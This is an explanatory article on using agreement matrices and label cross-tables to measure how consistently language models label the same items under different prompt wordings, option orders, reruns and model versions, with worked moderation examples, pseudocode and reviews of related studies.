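# Agreement matrices and confusion tables for finding which prompts or conditions a language model treats inconsistently

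## Comparing a language model with itself

Researchers and companies use large language models to label material, for example to sort comments into toxic and harmless, questions by the kind of answer they call for, or posts by the rule they break. The label depends on the item, but also on the wording of the question, the order of the options and the version of the model. To measure how much these things matter, one can have the model label the same items under different prompts or settings and count the labels that match. An agreement matrix shows the number of matching labels for every pair of prompts or settings. A confusion table shows, for one pair, which labels changed and what they changed to. Neither requires knowing the correct labels.

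### Same score, different labels

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how several models apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky to real posts. The model gemma4 labelled one test set, 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had already labelled, under two prompts. One prompt gave descriptions of the labels, the reasons behind them and the detailed rules. The other gave the label descriptions and, for each label, ten earlier posts as examples. gemma4 gave the same label under both prompts to only 82.4% of the posts, so about 176 posts changed label with the prompt. The researchers also scored each prompt by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged posts that were really unsafe with the share of unsafe posts that were flagged. The prompts scored 0.92 and 0.91, so F1 alone would give a platform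 little reason to prefer either one.

Part of this gap arises because the F1 score only measures whether posts were correctly labeled safe or unsafe, while the model chose among eleven labels. Thirty-one posts moved from "porn" to "figurative", another label for adult content, which does not affect the score. But 27 posts also moved from safe to unsafe, and human annotators agreed with the policy prompt on 22 of them. The two prompts also differ in more than wording, since one contains rules and the other contains examples.

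*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models as content moderators, reports the effect of a much smaller change, in which the experimenters swapped the two letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in one prompt. Before the swap, Qwen2.5-7B flagged 12% of the harmless items in one test set and missed 27% of the harmful ones. After it, the model flagged 6% and missed 33%. The average of the two error rates is 19.5% both times, so balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus that average, does not change. But at least 6% of the items changed label, because the flagging rate fell by six points in both groups. The true share could be a good deal higher, because labels that changed in opposite directions within a group would cancel out in these rates.

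A model can be equally accurate under two prompt wordings and still label some items differently. Suppose it labels 100 messages as toxic or harmless, once under wording A and once under wording B, and gets 90 right each time. If it mislabels the same ten messages under both wordings, the two sets of labels are identical. If it mislabels ten messages under A and a different ten under B, 20 labels differ. If it mislabels four messages under both, it mislabels six more only under A and another six only under B, so 12 labels differ.

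The number of errors therefore limits how much two equally accurate sets of labels can disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which concerns medical classifiers, describes error as the "space" for disagreement. If two prompt wordings are each 99% accurate, their labels can differ on at most 2% of the items. On a hard task, almost any level of disagreement is possible. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, reordered the answer options of a medical multiple-choice test. The accuracy of Llama2-13B-Chat, an older model, stayed near 35%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but about 60% of the questions got a different answer under at least one ordering.

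Newer models have steadier overall accuracy, but gains on some questions still cancel out losses on others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put a long string of meaningless pseudo-words before each question and left the question itself unchanged. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points across four benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it changed by only 0.6 points. However, after correction for sampling noise, the success rate on individual GPQA questions changed by an average of 4.9 points, rising on some and falling on others.

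### Tasks, conditions and runs

A labelling task has a set of items, a fixed list of labels and an instruction for choosing among them. The prompt is the text that the model receives, normally the instruction together with one item. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) instead uses "prompt" to mean one of the 500 test items that a model judges. Only 132 of these (26.4%) got the same class of verdict in every run across eight setups of the judging instructions. Occasionally, a model gives an answer that is not on the list of labels. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) labels such answers N/A, so that every item still has exactly one label.

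A *condition* is one fixed way of asking the model, including everything apart from the item that could affect the answer, such as the wording, the order of the options, the language, the model version and the settings. A *prompt variant* is a condition that differs from another only in the prompt's wording or layout. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompt variants, ten formal and ten conversational, for a task that sorts questions by the type of answer required, such as a number, a place or a person. One formal variant is an instruction to examine the meaning of the question and identify the answer type, and one conversational variant begins "If someone asks the following question". GPT-4o mini got 80.8% right with the first and 54.6% with the second. Errica and colleagues show a case in which adding just one article to the description of a category changed the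 label that GPT-3.5 gave to a question.

The two Bluesky prompts are two conditions but not two prompt variants, because they give the model different information. The same is true of switching from a four-step toxicity scale to a yes/no question, which also changes the list of labels. Prompt variants are usually meant to ask the same thing, so label changes between them are usually unintended, but when the instructions differ in meaning, the author of the second prompt intended some of the changes.

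A *run* is one pass of the model over all items under one condition. Two runs of the same condition can differ, mainly because of a setting called temperature. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, computing the probability of every candidate for each piece. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable candidate. At higher temperatures it draws at random, and the less probable candidates become more likely to be chosen as the temperature rises. Liu and the Bluesky researchers set the temperature to 0. Errica and colleagues did too, and also fixed the seed of the random number generator, but they still call the resulting behaviour quasi-deterministic.

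In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 60,668 news comments at the provider's default temperature and later labelled them all again with the same prompt. Its toxic-or-not decision changed for 2.4% of the comments, or about 1,450. Any comparison of two prompts on such a model includes some changes that would have occurred even with the same prompt. The disagreement between two runs of one condition, called the *rerun baseline*, measures how many.

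### From correct answers to a second set of labels

The usual tool for checking a classifier is the confusion matrix. Its rows stand for the correct labels, its columns for the labels the classifier gave, and each cell counts the items with that combination. For the 100 messages above, suppose that 20 are really toxic and that the model, under wording A, misses four of them and flags six harmless messages by mistake:

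| Correct label | A: toxic | A: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The cells from top left to bottom right form the *diagonal*, which counts the items whose row and column match, here 16 + 74 = 90 correct labels. The *off-diagonal* cells count each kind of mismatch. The row and column totals are the *marginals*. The *prevalence* of a label is the share of items that carry it, so toxic messages have a prevalence of 20% in this collection. Prevalence can vary greatly between collections, even on one platform. Majumdar and colleagues found that 2.7% of randomly drawn Bluesky posts were unsafe, compared with 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had already labelled.

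The whole subject rests on one change to this table. Take away the correct labels and put the labels from a second condition in their place. Suppose wording B misses seven toxic messages and flags three harmless ones, and shares four of its ten errors with A. The table then becomes:

| | B: toxic | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| A: harmless | 3 | 75 | 78 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

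This is a *label cross-table*. Its diagonal holds the 88 messages that got the same label twice, and the other two cells hold the 12 that did not. Anyone with the items, the model and two prompts can make one, as easily for ten thousand items as for a hundred. It requires no correct labels, which take money and human time to produce. Some texts may not even have a single correct label. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three trained human coders, and found that the models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that also divided the humans.

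Off-diagonal cells now count disagreements between the two conditions rather than errors. If only one label can be right, at least one condition is wrong about each of these items, but the table doesn't show which. Neither condition is the standard for the other, so the rows and columns could be swapped without losing information. The marginals now show how often each condition uses each label. A labels 22 messages toxic and B labels 16, which gives two estimates of a prevalence that is actually 20%.

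A message on the diagonal isn't necessarily labelled correctly either. In this example, three of the 75 messages that both wordings call harmless are toxic, and one of the 13 that both call toxic is harmless. Ganesh and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the answer options for a medical question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B's answer varied, while Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Comparing Llama3-8B-Instruct with itself would show perfect agreement on this question.

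### Two tables that look alike

A label cross-table covers one pair of conditions. With three wordings there are three pairs, and with Liu's 20 prompts there are 190. The *agreement matrix* puts all pairs on one page. Its rows and columns are conditions, and each cell holds one number for one pair, either the share of items with the same label or the share with different labels, the *disagreement rate*. With a third wording C, a matrix of disagreement rates for the 100 messages might look like this:

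| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 12% | 5% |
| B | 12% | 0% | 13% |
| C | 5% | 13% | 0% |

The matrix shows that wording B differs from the other two, but not how the labels change. The cross-table of A and B shows that nine messages labeled "toxic" under A are labeled "harmless" under B, while only three change in the other direction. Together these changes make up the 12% in the matrix, where each cell summarizes a whole cross-table in one number.

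People confuse agreement matrices with cross-tables because both are square, both often appear as coloured grids, and authors use "confusion matrix" and "agreement table" loosely for either. The quickest way to tell them apart is by the row headings, which are prompts, models or settings in an agreement matrix and labels in a cross-table. An agreement matrix therefore grows when somebody adds a condition, and a cross-table grows when the task has more labels. The diagonal of a cross-table shows where the two conditions agree. In an agreement matrix, the diagonal compares each condition with itself, so it is 0% disagreement unless the researcher ran each condition twice and entered the rerun baseline there. An agreement matrix is also the same above and below its diagonal, while a cross-table usually isn't, so it can show an imbalance, such as 9 against 3, that a single rate leaves out.

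### Where the tables come from

The methods are much older than language models. In the 1940s and 1950s statisticians worked out how to analyse paired tables, in which every person or object has two classifications, for instance before and after a treatment. Quinn McNemar published a test for the two-label case in 1947. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, a chance-corrected score for agreement between two human raters who sort the same material. Later scores, such as Krippendorff's alpha, allowed for more than two raters. Machine-learning researchers came to a similar question separately. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) compared classifiers of almost equal accuracy on eight datasets and found that between 4% and 53% of individuals got conflicting predictions, depending on the dataset. In the 2020s researchers began to compare prompts in the way they had compared raters.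 *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) advised researchers to paraphrase their prompt, run the versions on part of the data and compare the labels, for example with Krippendorff's alpha. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) turned this into a procedure for repeated runs as well as prompt variants. Liu named agreement between prompts "inter-prompt reliability" and drew the agreement matrix of the 20 prompts as a heatmap, and Ganesh and colleagues extended the idea of multiplicity from classifiers to prompts.

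### Four readings and three disputes

Researchers analyze these tables in four ways. Some report the share of items on which two conditions agree or disagree. Others use a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which counts only the agreement beyond what the marginals alone would produce. A third group examines the cells of the cross-table to see which labels replace which, and tests whether the changes go more often in one direction. A fourth group does not compare pairs of conditions, and instead measures how stable each item is, or how much of the variation comes from the wording, the run and the items.

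The approaches differ in how they distinguish a systematic difference between two prompts from the random changes that rerunning the same prompt would produce. They also differ in how their numbers change when nearly all items have the same label, and in what they take a disagreement to show, since the cause may be the prompt, the model or an item that can be read two ways.

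## Building the two tables step by step

All four readings start from the same stored lists of labels, one list per run. You build both tables by counting the labels in these lists. Most mistakes happen before the counting, when someone picks the items, words the prompts or turns the model's answers into labels.

### Collecting the labels

The first step is to choose one set of items and label all of them under every condition. Otherwise, a difference between two prompts may really be a difference between two sets of texts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 language models as judges that rated or compared pieces of text. It had five prompt wordings for each task but used only two on any one item. This is enough to measure how much a change of wording reduces agreement on average, but not to show which wording disagrees most with the others. Different items got different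 wordings, and an agreement matrix needs every item labelled under every wording.

The next step is to choose conditions that differ in one factor. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had two sizes of GPT-5.4 fill in a form for each of 1,500 hospital discharge notes. Each size used three prompts, giving six conditions. One prompt was in continuous prose, one asked for quotations from the note before the answers, and one was laid out as a questionnaire. With the larger model, changing the prompt changed the recorded main reason for admission on about 12% of the notes. Changing the model while keeping the same prompt changed it on 46% to 48%. Comparing only one prompt on the small model with another prompt on the large one would have mixed the two effects in a single rate.

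The way prompts reach the model is easy to overlook, but it is part of the condition and should stay the same while the wording changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and through an agent program that passed on the items in batches of fifty. When the task was to rate how well a summary holds together, two identical direct runs agreed on 99.8% of the items, while two identical runs through the agent program agreed on 68.4%.

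Each condition then needs at least two runs, since a model can change some labels even when the prompt stays the same. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, recommend deciding in advance how many prompts, repeated samples per prompt and models to use.

Comparing P conditions on N items takes P × N model calls rather than P² × N, because every comparison reuses the stored labels. The number of calls therefore grows more slowly than the matrix. Liu's 20 prompts on 500 questions took 10,000 calls, which provided the labels for comparing all 190 pairs of prompts. A second run of each prompt would bring the total to 20,000.

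### Turning answers into labels

A short program, the parser, searches the model's output for one of the permitted labels. If it finds none, the model may have declined to answer or written something the parser can't read. Both outcomes belong in the table as extra labels, such as "refused" and "unreadable".

How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), where language models sorted documents into sixteen categories, gpt-oss-20b gave unreadable answers on 9 of 38,377 documents and Mistral 7B on 2,771. The main analysis scored these as errors, so its accuracy figures reflect both how well a model classifies and how well it follows a format. Excluding every document on which any of the three prompts had produced an unreadable answer raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points under each prompt but did not change the ranking of the prompts.

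Murin also left out records that failed the format check. An analysis of the remaining items can't detect when a new wording changes whether the model answers at all. Bellibatlu and colleagues object to the opposite policy, treating "refused" as a label like any other, because a model that refuses everything would then agree with itself perfectly. They count an unreadable answer as a disagreement and remove any pair that contains a refusal. How refusals are handled matters because one of their judges declined about a quarter of the items in a task built on medical texts, while another declined none.

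Their objection applies to the rate, not to the cross-table. In a table with a "refused" row and column, items the model refused under both prompts sit in one cell, and items it refused under only one prompt sit in others, so anyone can calculate the disagreement rate with and without these cells and report both. Telling a refusal from an unreadable answer takes some care because each provider marks refusals with its own code, and a parser that recognises only one provider's code will find no refusals from the others.

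It also helps to store the finest labels the task allows, because you can merge labels later without new model calls, but splitting one means running everything again. Murin's form had 17 yes/no questions, with "not documented" as a third answer for notes that didn't mention the matter. Across 6,500 notes, the three prompts produced 24,523 disagreements. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", 7,688 remained.

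### Aligning the labels

Two conditions can use the same letter or word for different things. If one prompt lists the answer options in a different order, "B" stands for a different option, so the analyst has to convert letters back into options before counting. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models on multiple-choice questions under every rotation of the options, and counted a change only when the model chose a different option, whatever its letter.

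If the K options are numbered from 0 and each moves s places down the list, with those at the bottom returning to the top, option j lands at position (j + s) mod K, where "mod K" means the remainder after division by K. A chosen position r translates back to original option (r − s) mod K. With four options and a shift of one place, the order A B C D becomes D A B C, so a model that answers "B" has chosen the original option A.

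An unaligned table, which counts answers by letter, can make a consistent model look inconsistent and vice versa. A model that picks the same option in every order gives a different letter under each rotation, so the diagonal of the cross-table is empty. A model that always answers "A" picks a different option each time, but all its answers fall on the diagonal.

Reversed questions cause the same problem. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, gave models a question with several candidate answers and asked in one prompt for the correct ones and in another for the incorrect ones. One question asked for the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000, and offered 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 named 9 as correct, which is right. Asked for the incorrect answers, it named 9, 10 and 11. To align the two replies, Ahn and Yin treat every option missing from the second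 list as one that the model considers correct:

| Option | Asked for the correct ones | Asked for the incorrect ones, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | incorrect | correct |
| 8 | incorrect | correct |
| 9 | correct | incorrect |
| 10 | incorrect | incorrect |
| 11 | incorrect | incorrect |

They then compare the two sets of supposedly correct answers, {9} and {7, 8}, using the F1 score, which for two sets is twice the number of shared members divided by the sum of their sizes. Here F1 is 0, so the inconsistency score, 1 minus F1, is 1, the maximum. Without alignment, they would compare {9} with {9, 10, 11} and get an F1 of 0.5. A perfectly consistent model would have listed 7, 8, 10 and 11 as incorrect, and the unaligned comparison would have given it an F1 of 0.

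Averaged over three sets of questions, the inconsistency score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 40 for GPT-4 and between 60 and 80 for five open models from 2023 and 2024. Its standard deviation over five runs of the same prompts was less than one point, and it changed by up to about ten points when Ahn and Yin reworded both prompts, so chance and wording explain little of the inconsistency. Trouble with negation seems to explain part of it. Models with higher scores also tended to make more errors on a separate test of negation, and GPT-4's score fell when the prompt explained that the incorrect options are the ones that aren't correct. The alignment rule may also raise the score, because when a model lists only the most obvious wrong answers, the rule treats it as judging all the rest correct.

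With yes/no questions, failing to align the answers can hide a near-total reversal. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) examines models that answer such questions with a probability. Putting "Is it false that" in front of the question hardly changed the probability, so a cross-table of the raw answers would show almost complete agreement. After alignment, one model's decision was reversed on 98% of the items. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues found a milder version when they asked models whether using a certain tool was a wise choice and, in other prompts, whether it was a mistake. Four of the 16 models leaned strongly towards "No" under both phrasings, so some of their raw answers match where their aligned answers conflict.

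The opposite error makes a consistent model look inconsistent. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* included a prompt that asked whether a text contained factual errors, so "NO" meant that the text was accurate. Under the other prompts, an accurate text received a "YES", and the scoring counted the two answers as a contradiction even when both were correct. The apparent rate of contradiction was nearly the same for every judge, which led Bellibatlu and colleagues to conclude that the prompt was at fault. They withdrew the data and rewrote the prompts so that each answer means the same thing under all of them.

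Rewriting is the safer remedy because a reversed question often has no exact translation. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reverses moral questions in two ways, by changing "approve" to "oppose" and by recasting the whole question, and acknowledges that neither gives a perfect logical opposite. A person may neither approve nor oppose. Likewise, a "no" to a moderation prompt that asks whether a message is acceptable could correspond to either "violating" or "unclear" in a prompt that offers all three labels.

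### Counting

Write a(x) for the aligned label that item x gets under condition a. The label cross-table of conditions a and b has the cells

n_ij = the number of items x with a(x) = i and b(x) = j

and the disagreement rate is the share of items off the diagonal:

d(a, b) = 1 − (n_11 + n_22 + … + n_KK) / N

Here K is the number of labels, including "refused" and "unreadable". In pseudocode, with two runs per condition, the whole procedure is:

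```
for a in conditions:
    for run in 1, 2:
        for x in items:
            answer = ask_model(a, x)
            label[a, run, x] = align(parse(answer), a, x)

function compare(a, run_a, b, run_b):
    n = table of zeros, one row and one column per label
    for x in items:
        add 1 to n[label[a, run_a, x], label[b, run_b, x]]
    return n and 1 - (sum of the diagonal of n) / N

for each pair of different conditions a, b:
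    compare(a, 1, b, 1)      # cells off the matrix diagonal
for a in conditions:
    compare(a, 1, a, 2)      # rerun baseline, on the diagonal
```

The program should match labels by item number, not by position in the list. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' agent experiment, one batch came back eight items short. If they had kept it, every later label would have moved up eight places and been compared with the label of a different item.

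As an invented example, suppose that a moderation team has a model sort 1,000 messages into violating, unclear and acceptable, using three wordings of the same prompt. The model gives a readable answer every time. Prompts A and B produce this cross-table:

| | B: violating | B: unclear | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: violating | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| A: unclear | 2 | 20 | 38 | 60 |
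| A: acceptable | 3 | 5 | 892 | 900 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 935 | 1,000 |

The diagonal holds 30 + 20 + 892 = 942 messages. The other 58 changed label, so the disagreement rate is 5.8%. Prompts A and C give:

| | C: violating | C: unclear | C: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: violating | 28 | 6 | 6 | 40 |
| A: unclear | 6 | 33 | 21 | 60 |
| A: acceptable | 6 | 21 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 900 | 1,000 |

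Here 66 messages changed label, or 6.6%. Finally, the team runs prompt A again without changing anything:

| | A again: violating | A again: unclear | A again: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: violating | 36 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| A: unclear | 2 | 50 | 8 | 60 |
| A: acceptable | 2 | 8 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rerun baseline of A is 24 messages, or 2.4%. The team should keep these counts even if it also publishes row or column percentages, which depend on how common each label is.

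The comparison of B with C needs its own count, because the tables that involve A don't determine it. Suppose that 81 messages differ, or 8.1%, and that prompts B and C have the same rerun baseline as A. The agreement matrix, filled with disagreement rates, is then:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| B | 5.8% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| C | 6.6% | 8.1% | 2.4% |

Each cell off the diagonal compares one run of one prompt with one run of another. With two runs per prompt, each pair of prompts has four such comparisons, and their average is less noisy than any one of them.

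### Grades and multiple labels

The disagreement rate treats all label changes alike. This loses information when the labels form a scale, because a move from 4 to 5 is smaller than a move from 1 to 5. Liu gives partial credit for such labels by defining the agreement on one item as 1 − |s − t| / D, where s and t are the two grades and D is the largest possible distance between grades. On a scale from 1 to 5, grades 4 and 5 have an agreement of 0.75, and grades 1 and 5 have an agreement of 0.

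The choice of agreement measure can change the results a good deal. Liu had GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model grade the truthfulness of political statements on a six-step scale, again under 20 prompts. Pairs of prompts gave exactly the same grade to between 46% and 71% of the statements. With partial credit for close grades, the pairs' agreement scores differed by only about three percentage points. Some of this narrowing comes from the formula, which gives even badly matched prompts a fairly high score. In *JudgeSense*, too, most changes on the five-point scale were small. Rewording the prompt lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points more than a rerun did, but this gap fell to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to high (4 or 5) and low.

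In the moderation example, one could place "unclear" halfway between the other two labels and count a move to or from it as half a disagreement. A and B would then disagree by 3.3% instead of 5.8%, A and C by 3.9%, and A and its rerun by 1.4%. This is justified if "unclear" stands for a mild violation, but not if it means that the message lacks context, because then it isn't on the scale at all. Murin declined to rank "not documented" between "yes" and "no" because that label describes the evidence and not the patient.

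When a task allows several labels per item, an item no longer falls into a single cell. Murin's form listed 47 reasons for admission, and the model could choose any number of them. For each note, Murin compared two prompts using the Jaccard index, which is the number of reasons both prompts yielded divided by the number that at least one yielded. If one prompt yields "infection" and "kidney injury" and the other only "infection", the index is 1/2. Two empty sets count as full agreement. The average over all notes replaces the agreement rate.

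The Jaccard index falls whenever one prompt produces longer lists than another, and Murin's prompts averaged 1.83, 1.62 and 1.49 reasons per note. The index also doesn't show which labels replace which. Murin therefore also had the model name one main reason, which allows an ordinary cross-table with 47 rows and columns. On the smaller model, between 68% and 74% of the notes lay on the diagonal, depending on the pair of prompts. Another solution is to make a separate yes/no cross-table for each label.

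### Ordering the rows

A matrix of three prompts is readable in any order, but with 20 prompts the order determines which patterns a reader can see. Alphabetical order scatters similar prompts across the grid. Placing them next to each other makes their low disagreement rates form a visible block along the diagonal.

Hierarchical clustering finds such an order. In the common version, average linkage, every condition starts as its own group. The program merges the two groups with the lowest disagreement, averaged over all pairs with one member in each, and repeats until one group is left. In the example, A and B merge at 5.8%, and C joins them at 7.35%, the average of 6.6% and 8.1%. For clustering, the program replaces the rerun baselines on the diagonal with zeros. The merges form a tree, and the ends of its branches give the order of the rows and columns.

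The two sides of any fork in the tree can trade places, so one tree allows many orders. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses optimal leaf ordering, which picks the order that makes neighbours as similar as possible. It applies this to a matrix of how similarly 30 statistical models ranked chatbots. The reordered matrix showed clear blocks, which matched a known difference in how the models were built. In a matrix of prompts, a block is a reason to look for something its members share, such as the order of the instructions.

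The groups that clustering produces depend on the measure used. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) uses correlations between grades to cluster language models that grade programming homework, and treats a high correlation as a sign that two models give identical ratings. But a model that always gives one point less than another correlates perfectly with it and never agrees with it. Disagreement is a better measure for finding models that assign the same grades.

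It also helps to check whether the groups reappear in new data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) clusters methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and compares the resulting trees across models and datasets. For each pair of methods, it records the height at which the two first join the same group, then correlates these heights between trees. The same check works for prompts, with one tree from the first set of runs and another from the second.

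Clustering software accepts any table of numbers, including ones that don't behave like distances. The groups are easier to trust if two conditions that are both close to a third must also be fairly close to each other. The disagreement rate guarantees this. If A and C give an item different labels, B's label can match at most one of them, so every item that separates A from C also separates B from at least one of the two. Counting over all items gives the triangle inequality:

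d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

In the example, the rates of 5.8% and 6.6% mean that B and C can disagree on at most 12.4% of the messages. Liu's distance-weighted measure and the average Jaccard index have the same property once subtracted from 1.

If 1 − Cohen's kappa is the distance between prompts, two prompts can be farther apart than the sum of their distances to a third. Suppose that prompt A flags only the first of 100 messages, prompt C flags only the second, and prompt B flags both. Kappa is 0.66 for A and B and 0.66 for B and C, which many researchers would consider substantial agreement. For A and C it is −0.01, slightly worse than chance. The distance between A and C is therefore 1.01, while their distances to B add up to only 0.68. A clustering program will still draw a tree from these values, but it may group A and C together because both resemble B.

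If the analyst drops unreadable answers separately for each pair, the disagreement rate between A and C can exceed the sum of their disagreement rates with B. Suppose that B's answers are unreadable on exactly the items where A and C differ, and match theirs on all the others. B then agrees perfectly with both, while A and C disagree with each other. The analyst can prevent this by keeping "unreadable" as a label or by leaving out the same items for every pair.

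## The case for plain agreement rates

The simplest way to read an agreement matrix is to use the rates without adjusting them. In the moderation example, prompts A and B disagree on 5.8% of the messages, so adopting B instead of A would have changed the labels on 58 of the team's 1,000 messages. Supporters of plain rates hold that this is the number that matters, because the people who write the messages, moderate them or count the violations all deal with the labels themselves. The rate requires no estimate of how often two prompts would match by chance, and it means the same thing whether there are two labels or 47.

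Doctors face the same choice of measure when they compare diagnoses. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between absolute and relative measures. A scale that is off by half a kilogram makes the same absolute error with everyone, but the error is much larger relative to the differences in weight among newborns than among adults. The agreement rate is an absolute measure, while Cohen's kappa is a relative one because it depends on how varied the cases are. In two constructed examples, two rheumatologists look for worsening joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays and agree on 38, or 83%. Kappa is 0.45 when they see worsening in 80% of the pairs and 0.63 when they see it in 37%. But a doctor who asks how likely a colleague is to give the same diagnosis should get the same answer in both examples.

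An experiment with human raters supports using plain rates to compare sets of labels, though not as exact estimates of reliability. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. They chose the lengths so that raters would guess only between the two longest bars. Two people who guess will then match on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so the number of lucky matches is twice the number of shared wrong answers. For each of 384 rating sessions, they subtracted the share of lucky matches from the agreement rate to get the true reliability. The plain rate accounted for 84% of the variation in true reliability, and kappa for 31%, but the plain rate was 13 percentage points too high on average. It also tracked true reliability closely partly because true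 reliability was calculated from it.

### Twenty wordings of one instruction

Liu's study of inter-prompt reliability applies the plain agreement rate to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The models sorted 500 questions from the TREC dataset by answer type and graded 1,200 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, 200 for each of the six grades. Each task had its own ten formal and ten conversational prompts, all with the same capitalisation and spacing.

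The *pairwise agreement rate* of two prompts is 1 minus their disagreement rate, or PAR(a, b) = 1 − d(a, b). With P prompts there are M = P(P − 1)/2 pairs, and Liu summarises their rates by the mean and standard deviation:

mean = (sum of PAR(a, b) over all pairs) / M

SD = √( (sum of (PAR(a, b) − mean)² over all pairs) / (M − 1) )

If two researchers each pick a different one of the 20 prompts at random, the mean agreement rate is the probability that they get the same label for a randomly chosen item. The standard deviation measures how much agreement varies from one pair of prompts to another.

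For GPT-4o mini on TREC, the mean agreement rate was 0.71, so two such researchers would get different labels for about 145 of the 500 questions. Liu notes that among human annotators, disagreement above about 20% usually counts as a problem. The agreement rates in the heatmaps ranged over more than 40 percentage points, with a standard deviation above 0.1. For GPT-4o mini, the low rates mostly involved particular prompts, including one formal and one conversational.

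Accuracy on TREC also varied widely:

| Model | Formal prompts: range (mean) | Conversational prompts: range (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62.8–80.8% (73.7%) | 54.6–79.6% (69.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2–71.6% (59.5%) | 41.2–75.6% (56.0%) |

These figures come from the study's results table. The study's introduction gives a range of 61% to 90%, which matches neither model's results. The formal prompts did about four points better on average, but the differences within each style were much larger, so requiring formal prompts would not have solved the problem.

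GPT-4o mini's best and worst TREC prompts must disagree on at least 26.2% of the questions, the difference between their accuracies, and can disagree on at most 64.6%, the sum of their error rates. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves this upper limit for any two models. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) uses the same disagreement rate, which it calls *churn*, to compare a model with its updated version.

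Liu's two models are small by current standards, and larger models are often more consistent. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions and compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the wordings. The two results differed on 17.7% of grade-school maths problems for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 4.1% for the largest. On short factual questions, they still differed 15% of the time for the largest model.

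### Does the fact-checking task resist rewording?

Liu concludes that wording matters much less on PolitiFact than on TREC, because the model can rely on what it knows about the facts. The main evidence is that agreement varies little under the score that gives partial credit for close grades. But with six equally spaced grades, two sets of random grades would score 0.61 on average. Liu used the same kind of score to measure how close the models came to PolitiFact's own grades. A model that gave every claim the same middle grade would get 0.70, while Llama averaged 0.709 and GPT-4o mini 0.763. The prompts also allowed a seventh answer, "no verdict", which is not on the six-grade scale, and Liu does not explain how it is counted in the score.

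When only identical grades count as agreement, the standard deviations of agreement are still low, at 0.051 and 0.063 for the two models. Liu reads this as "stubborn consistency", meaning that the model reaches the same wrong answer whatever the prompt. But even the pair of prompts that agreed most gave different grades to 29% of the claims, the same share as the average pair of TREC prompts with GPT-4o mini. A low standard deviation only means that all pairs disagree at similar rates. The standard deviation would be zero if every pair disagreed on exactly half of the claims.

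Liu also describes the effects of wording as "stochastic", or random. The study can't establish this, because each prompt ran only once. A model that always gives the same label to the same prompt could produce the same matrix. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports such a case, in which models selected important genes from a table of measurements. Two similar prompts led to different selections, although each gave highly stable results when repeated. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been responding to a small difference in meaning.

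The labels do depend on chance in another sense, if the wording a researcher writes is itself a matter of chance. The mean agreement rate then estimates how often two researchers' labels would match, provided that the study's prompts resemble those that researchers write. Liu wrote all 20 prompts and acknowledges that prompts from several people would probably vary more.

### Voting over prompts

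If one wording is unreliable, a researcher can run several and keep the most common label for each item. Liu tested this *majority voting* on TREC with groups of three, five and ten prompts. For GPT-4o mini, mean agreement rose from 0.71 between single prompts to nearly 0.9 between groups of five and about 0.95 between groups of ten. Using ten prompts also raised mean accuracy by about 9%, but it cost ten times as much.

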